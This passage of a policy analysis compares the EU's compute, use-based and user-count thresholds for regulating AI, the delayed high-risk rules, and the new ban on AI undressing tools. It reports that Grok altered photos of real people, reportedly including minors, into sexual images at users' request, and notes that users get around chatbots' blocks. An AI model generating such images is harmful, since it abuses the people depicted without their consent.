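- the model's reach among businesses, which counts as high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered individual users.

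Money appears only as a way to estimate compute, and the estimate is rough because the price of renting chips changes. Estimating from energy use would avoid that problem, but newer chips do more computation with the same energy.

Designation addresses the main weakness of California's law, which can't cover a strong model below its threshold. But Annex XIII gives no weights for its criteria, so a developer can't predict whether the Commission will designate its model. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must then wait six months after designation before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

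The mention of biological sequences probably doesn't solve the problem of small biology models, because these rules cover only general-purpose models. A model that could only design proteins would fall outside them, no matter how dangerous those proteins were.

CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a proposal from researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre to give more weight to reach, the number of people who use a model. This makes sense for harms that grow with use. If 50 million people ask a mediocre model about their medicines, its mistakes matter more than those of a brilliant model with 500 users. Reach is a much less useful measure for a model that could help one person make a weapon.

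### Whether 10^25 is out of date

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that were probably above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Developers disclosed too little about many of these models, so Epoch AI estimated their compute from test scores. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model estimated at 2×10^25 FLOP could easily be below 10^25.

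*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that the number of models above the compute threshold will keep rising, to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the unit didn't grow, it would have roughly three to nine models per employee at the end of 2028.

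*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. It also reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision combined with a way to rebut the presumption. France has a clear interest in the change. Epoch AI's list puts two models from the Paris company Mistral at 1.1×10^25 and 2.1×10^25, so both would fall below a threshold of 3×10^25.

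The think tank CERRE (2025) objects more generally that a compute threshold departs from the principle that laws should treat technologies neutrally.

The AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold as technology improves, whereas California's technology department can only advise the legislature. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update in April 2026. EU lawmakers amended the AI Act that summer, but none of the 47 recitals explaining the changes mentions the compute threshold.

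Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, would reduce the workload. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a compute estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above that level. But that threshold, which California uses, would probably have missed GPT-5. The EU would have had fewer false alarms, which developers can contest, but more missed cases, which the Commission has to find for itself.

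The number of models also overstates the work, because twelve developers made all 33 and each can reuse much of its safety process for new models. It would be better to keep the threshold at 10^25 and make rebuttal quick for developers whose models are clearly behind the frontier. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, recommend regular reviews of the threshold, which would at least let developers know when it might change.

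### Uses that count as high-risk

For finished systems, the AI Act mostly ignores how the developer built them and considers what they are for. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas:

- biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces
- critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water
- education
- employment
- essential services, including public benefits and credit
- policing
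- migration and border control
- courts and elections.

AI is also high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device.

Price doesn't affect how the Act treats an AI system. The Act applies to AI that a company supplies "in return for payment or free of charge", according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A $1 chatbot is high-risk if an employer buys it to rank job applicants with the seller's approval, while an A$8 million room-booking system is not.

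The Commission can add uses to the list, but it must consider factors including how many people a use could harm, how badly, whether they can opt out, how vulnerable they are, and whether the result can be reversed. A consequence-based trigger should include these factors, none of which measures cost or compute.

However, the Commission asks these questions about a whole category of use, not about each system. A hiring tool that one company uses on 30 applicants is classed as high-risk, and so is one that rejects three million people a year. Canada's score distinguishes between systems within a category, but it also leaves out the number of people affected.

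The EU sensibly lets a company's size affect how demanding its obligations are, but not whether the rules apply to it. For example, small and medium-sized companies may follow a simpler version of the rules on quality management.

The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging or Revenue NSW's bank orders. Robodebt fits a use listed in Annex III, which includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, but the Act applies only to systems that infer how to produce their output. Its recitals exclude software that just follows rules written by people. Idaho's formula is a borderline case because the state derived it from data.

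### The exemption for minor tasks

A system used in one of the listed areas can still avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk and does only a minor task. The Act gives four grounds. The examples in the table are illustrations of how they might apply:

| Ground for exemption | Possible example |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming job applications by date |
| Improving work that a person has finished | Correcting the grammar in a teacher's report |
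| Detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing human review | Flagging marks that differ from a teacher's usual ones |
| Preparing for an assessment | Translating documents for an asylum officer |

The last ground, preparation, is the most worrying because preparatory work can determine the outcome of a case. If a translation turns "I was arrested twice" into "I was arrested", the officer may never know about the second arrest. Canada's directive covers a system that produces summaries to help an official decide, but a European company could argue that such a summary is only preparation.

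The Act limits this loophole by classifying a system as high-risk whenever it profiles people, which roughly means using personal data to evaluate them. A tool that scores benefit claimants can't be exempted as performing a minor task, even if a caseworker makes the final decision. This rule is stricter than the American "principal basis" test.

The system's supplier decides whether the exemption applies, so this is another form of self-assessment. But the supplier must write down its reasoning before launch, give authorities the document if they ask, and register the system in an EU database. Regulators could then spot-check the exempted systems, if companies register them.

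Nobody can yet know how often companies will misclassify their systems, because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. But lawmakers have already admitted to errors in the categories themselves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the old definition of a safety component risked raising false alarms by making too many systems high-risk, and narrows it to exclude features that only add convenience or efficiency. The regulation also describes what looks like a missed case. It warns that biased tools for scoring applications for public permits or licences can restrict people's rights, but discusses them as an example of AI outside the high-risk category.

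### Why the high-risk rules are late

That regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed the high-risk duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the present dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, such as on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
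| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on undressing tools and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The duties for Annex III uses were due in August 2026, so the delay is 16 months. For regulated products, it is a year.

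Lawmakers gave two main reasons. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready, and several countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

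Companies and national governments had complained about the pace, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use AI to decide who gets credit, welcomed the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes more cosmetic than real because they delayed the requirements without fixing that problem.

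The compute-based rules took effect on schedule, while the consequence-based ones were delayed. The delay was caused by the number of people who have to act when regulating by use, not by difficulty in telling which systems are high-risk. The high-risk rules cover companies in many industries and need authorities in 27 countries. For general-purpose models, the Commission hasn't requested standards and relies on a code of practice instead, which is practical when a dozen developers answer to one regulator.

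The delay also gives companies a reason to release systems before the new requirements take effect. A company that puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting those requirements until it makes a significant change. New South Wales and Canada made similar exceptions for older systems.

### The line of 45 million users

The Digital Services Act sets its threshold by number of users, not by money or compute. An online platform or search engine counts as "very large" if at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use it each month. It must then assess the risks of its service every year, reduce them, and pay for an independent audit.

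A threshold based on user numbers has some of the advantages of a spending threshold. Platforms already count their users to sell advertising, and the DSA requires them to publish the figure. The threshold doesn't become outdated as technology improves, and the Commission can adjust it if the EU's population changes. User numbers also have some connection to harm, because the same bad decision does more damage on a service with 100 million users than on one with 10,000.

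But the number of users doesn't measure how badly each person could be hurt. A recipe site with 50 million visitors would be above the threshold, while a forum where 5,000 people trade sexual images of their classmates would be far below it.

The DSA's user threshold also counts the wrong people for some harms, since the victims of an undressing app, for example, usually don't use it. Suppose 20,000 people in the EU use such an app each month, and each makes ten images, each of a different woman. The app has 200,000 victims a month, but its user count is only 0.04% of the threshold. A measure of the affected population should count the people in the images.

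### Small undressing apps and Grok

*Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes undressing apps that are easy to use: they need only an email address and an ordinary portrait, and the first few images are free. Such apps are probably cheap to build too, because anyone can download an open image model such as Stable Diffusion and adapt it. According to Epoch AI, training Stable Diffusion 3 reportedly took less than 10^23 FLOP, which would cost under $190,000 at October 2026 prices, but the app's owner doesn't have to pay for that training.

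No image model on the market was clearly above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. The EU uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, which brings basic duties such as documentation. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that this threshold covers text-to-image models, and that Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above it. Freshfields notes that the figure is only indicative, and that a model for one narrow task, such as sharpening images, doesn't count as general-purpose.

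An app owner who modifies an open model would rarely become responsible for it under these rules. The modification has to use more than a third of the original model's compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model of 10^23 FLOP, that threshold is 3.3×10^22 FLOP. If the owner used 100 chip-hours to teach the model to undress people, the training would take about 1.4×10^20 FLOP, less than half a percent of the threshold, and cost around $270.

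Nobody has a reliable count of the victims of sexual deepfakes. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs). The search found 46 women, about one in six female MEPs, and four men "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes. These counts include people whose names appeared only in leftover search results or on pages advertising undressing apps. The search found manipulated images of eight MEPs, all women, still online. Famous people attract more of this abuse, so the rate can't be applied to women in general, but schoolgirls have also been victims.

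Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok-3 with 4.6×10^26 FLOP. A training run of that size would cost about $870 million at October 2026 prices.

In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok altered photographs of real people to make them appear undressed when X users asked it to. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, the people depicted included celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors. Jaruszewski (2026), in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, reported on 7 January that this was still happening. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which excludes images of adults.

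The table shows which triggers applied to each:

| | Small undressing app | Grok on X |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes for the language model; unclear for whatever generated the images |
| High-risk use under Annex III | No | No |
| 45 million monthly users | No | Yes, through X |
| Ban since 2 December 2026 | Yes | Yes, unless its safeguards are adequate |

As the second row shows, Annex III, the EU's most detailed consequence-based list, did not cover a severe harm in either case. It mostly covers decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or let them into the country, and undressing someone isn't a decision about them. Before the ban, none of the three triggers covered the small apps.

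Grok was above the user threshold and probably the compute threshold, but this didn't protect anyone. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, months after the episode. The DSA was already in force, and X had written three yearly risk reports under it. Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

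Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X or closely related to it, so X should have included it. She also cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year, or one safety employee for every 28 to 42 million users.

The user threshold therefore identified the right company well in advance, but the company's own assessment then left out the dangerous product. The Commission opened an investigation but had not reached a decision by early December 2026.

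### Banning the use

The new ban applies to AI systems of any size, from a free app with 50 users to a chatbot with 80 million. It covers AI that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. It also covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material.

A company may not offer a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also may not offer a general tool from which users can predictably get such images, unless the company has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, such as filters on requests and results. A user breaks the ban only by making the material on purpose.

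A general tool's size may still matter when a regulator decides whether its safeguards are adequate. Suppose a chatbot's filters stop 99.9% of attempts to make nude images of real people. If people make 10 million attempts, 10,000 images get through, more than an app with no filters would produce from 5,000 requests. OpenAI and Google already block such requests, though Köver notes that users can get around the blocks.

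Open models are harder to regulate. The civil-society group AlgorithmWatch warned that making their developers liable for every possible misuse would hold back research and leave the market to a few large companies. Lawmakers took this concern into account. According to Köver, if someone removes an open model's safeguards, the result counts as a new system and that person is responsible for it. This rule works much better for such changes than the one-third compute rule, since removing a filter takes almost no computing.

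The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Small companies face the lower of the two limits, so an app with €1 million in yearly sales could be fined at most €70,000. An app owner outside the EU might not pay even that. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and Germany's authority has received more than 40 new posts for AI work.

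The Commission has found a better way to reach the small apps, which is to go through the few very large companies they depend on for customers. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep people from finding undressing tools. It could do this because those services are above the DSA's user threshold, even though all the small apps are below it.

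Shultz and colleagues want to extend this approach to payment companies, web hosts and the sites that advertise the apps. They also want search engines to remove all results for websites that authorities have seized, since 26 MEPs still had search records from sites that had been taken down. They note that the EU sets no fixed deadline for removing the images, while the United States and the United Kingdom require removal within 48 hours.

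A ban works here because hardly anyone has a good reason to make such an image without consent. The EU couldn't ban AI that calculates benefits or finds flaws in software, because both are useful when done properly. Someone still has to decide which of those systems to examine.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new law when it wasn't fully enforcing the ones it had. She has a point about Grok, which the DSA already covered, but the small apps were below every threshold. Even for Grok, the ban helps because it requires the safeguards themselves, so X can't comply just by rating the risk as low.

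The Omnibus also put the Commission in charge of supervising AI built into very large platforms. The Commission is supposed to start with the platform's own risk assessment under the DSA, but X left Grok out of that assessment three times. The Commission should use its power to investigate without waiting for a better assessment.
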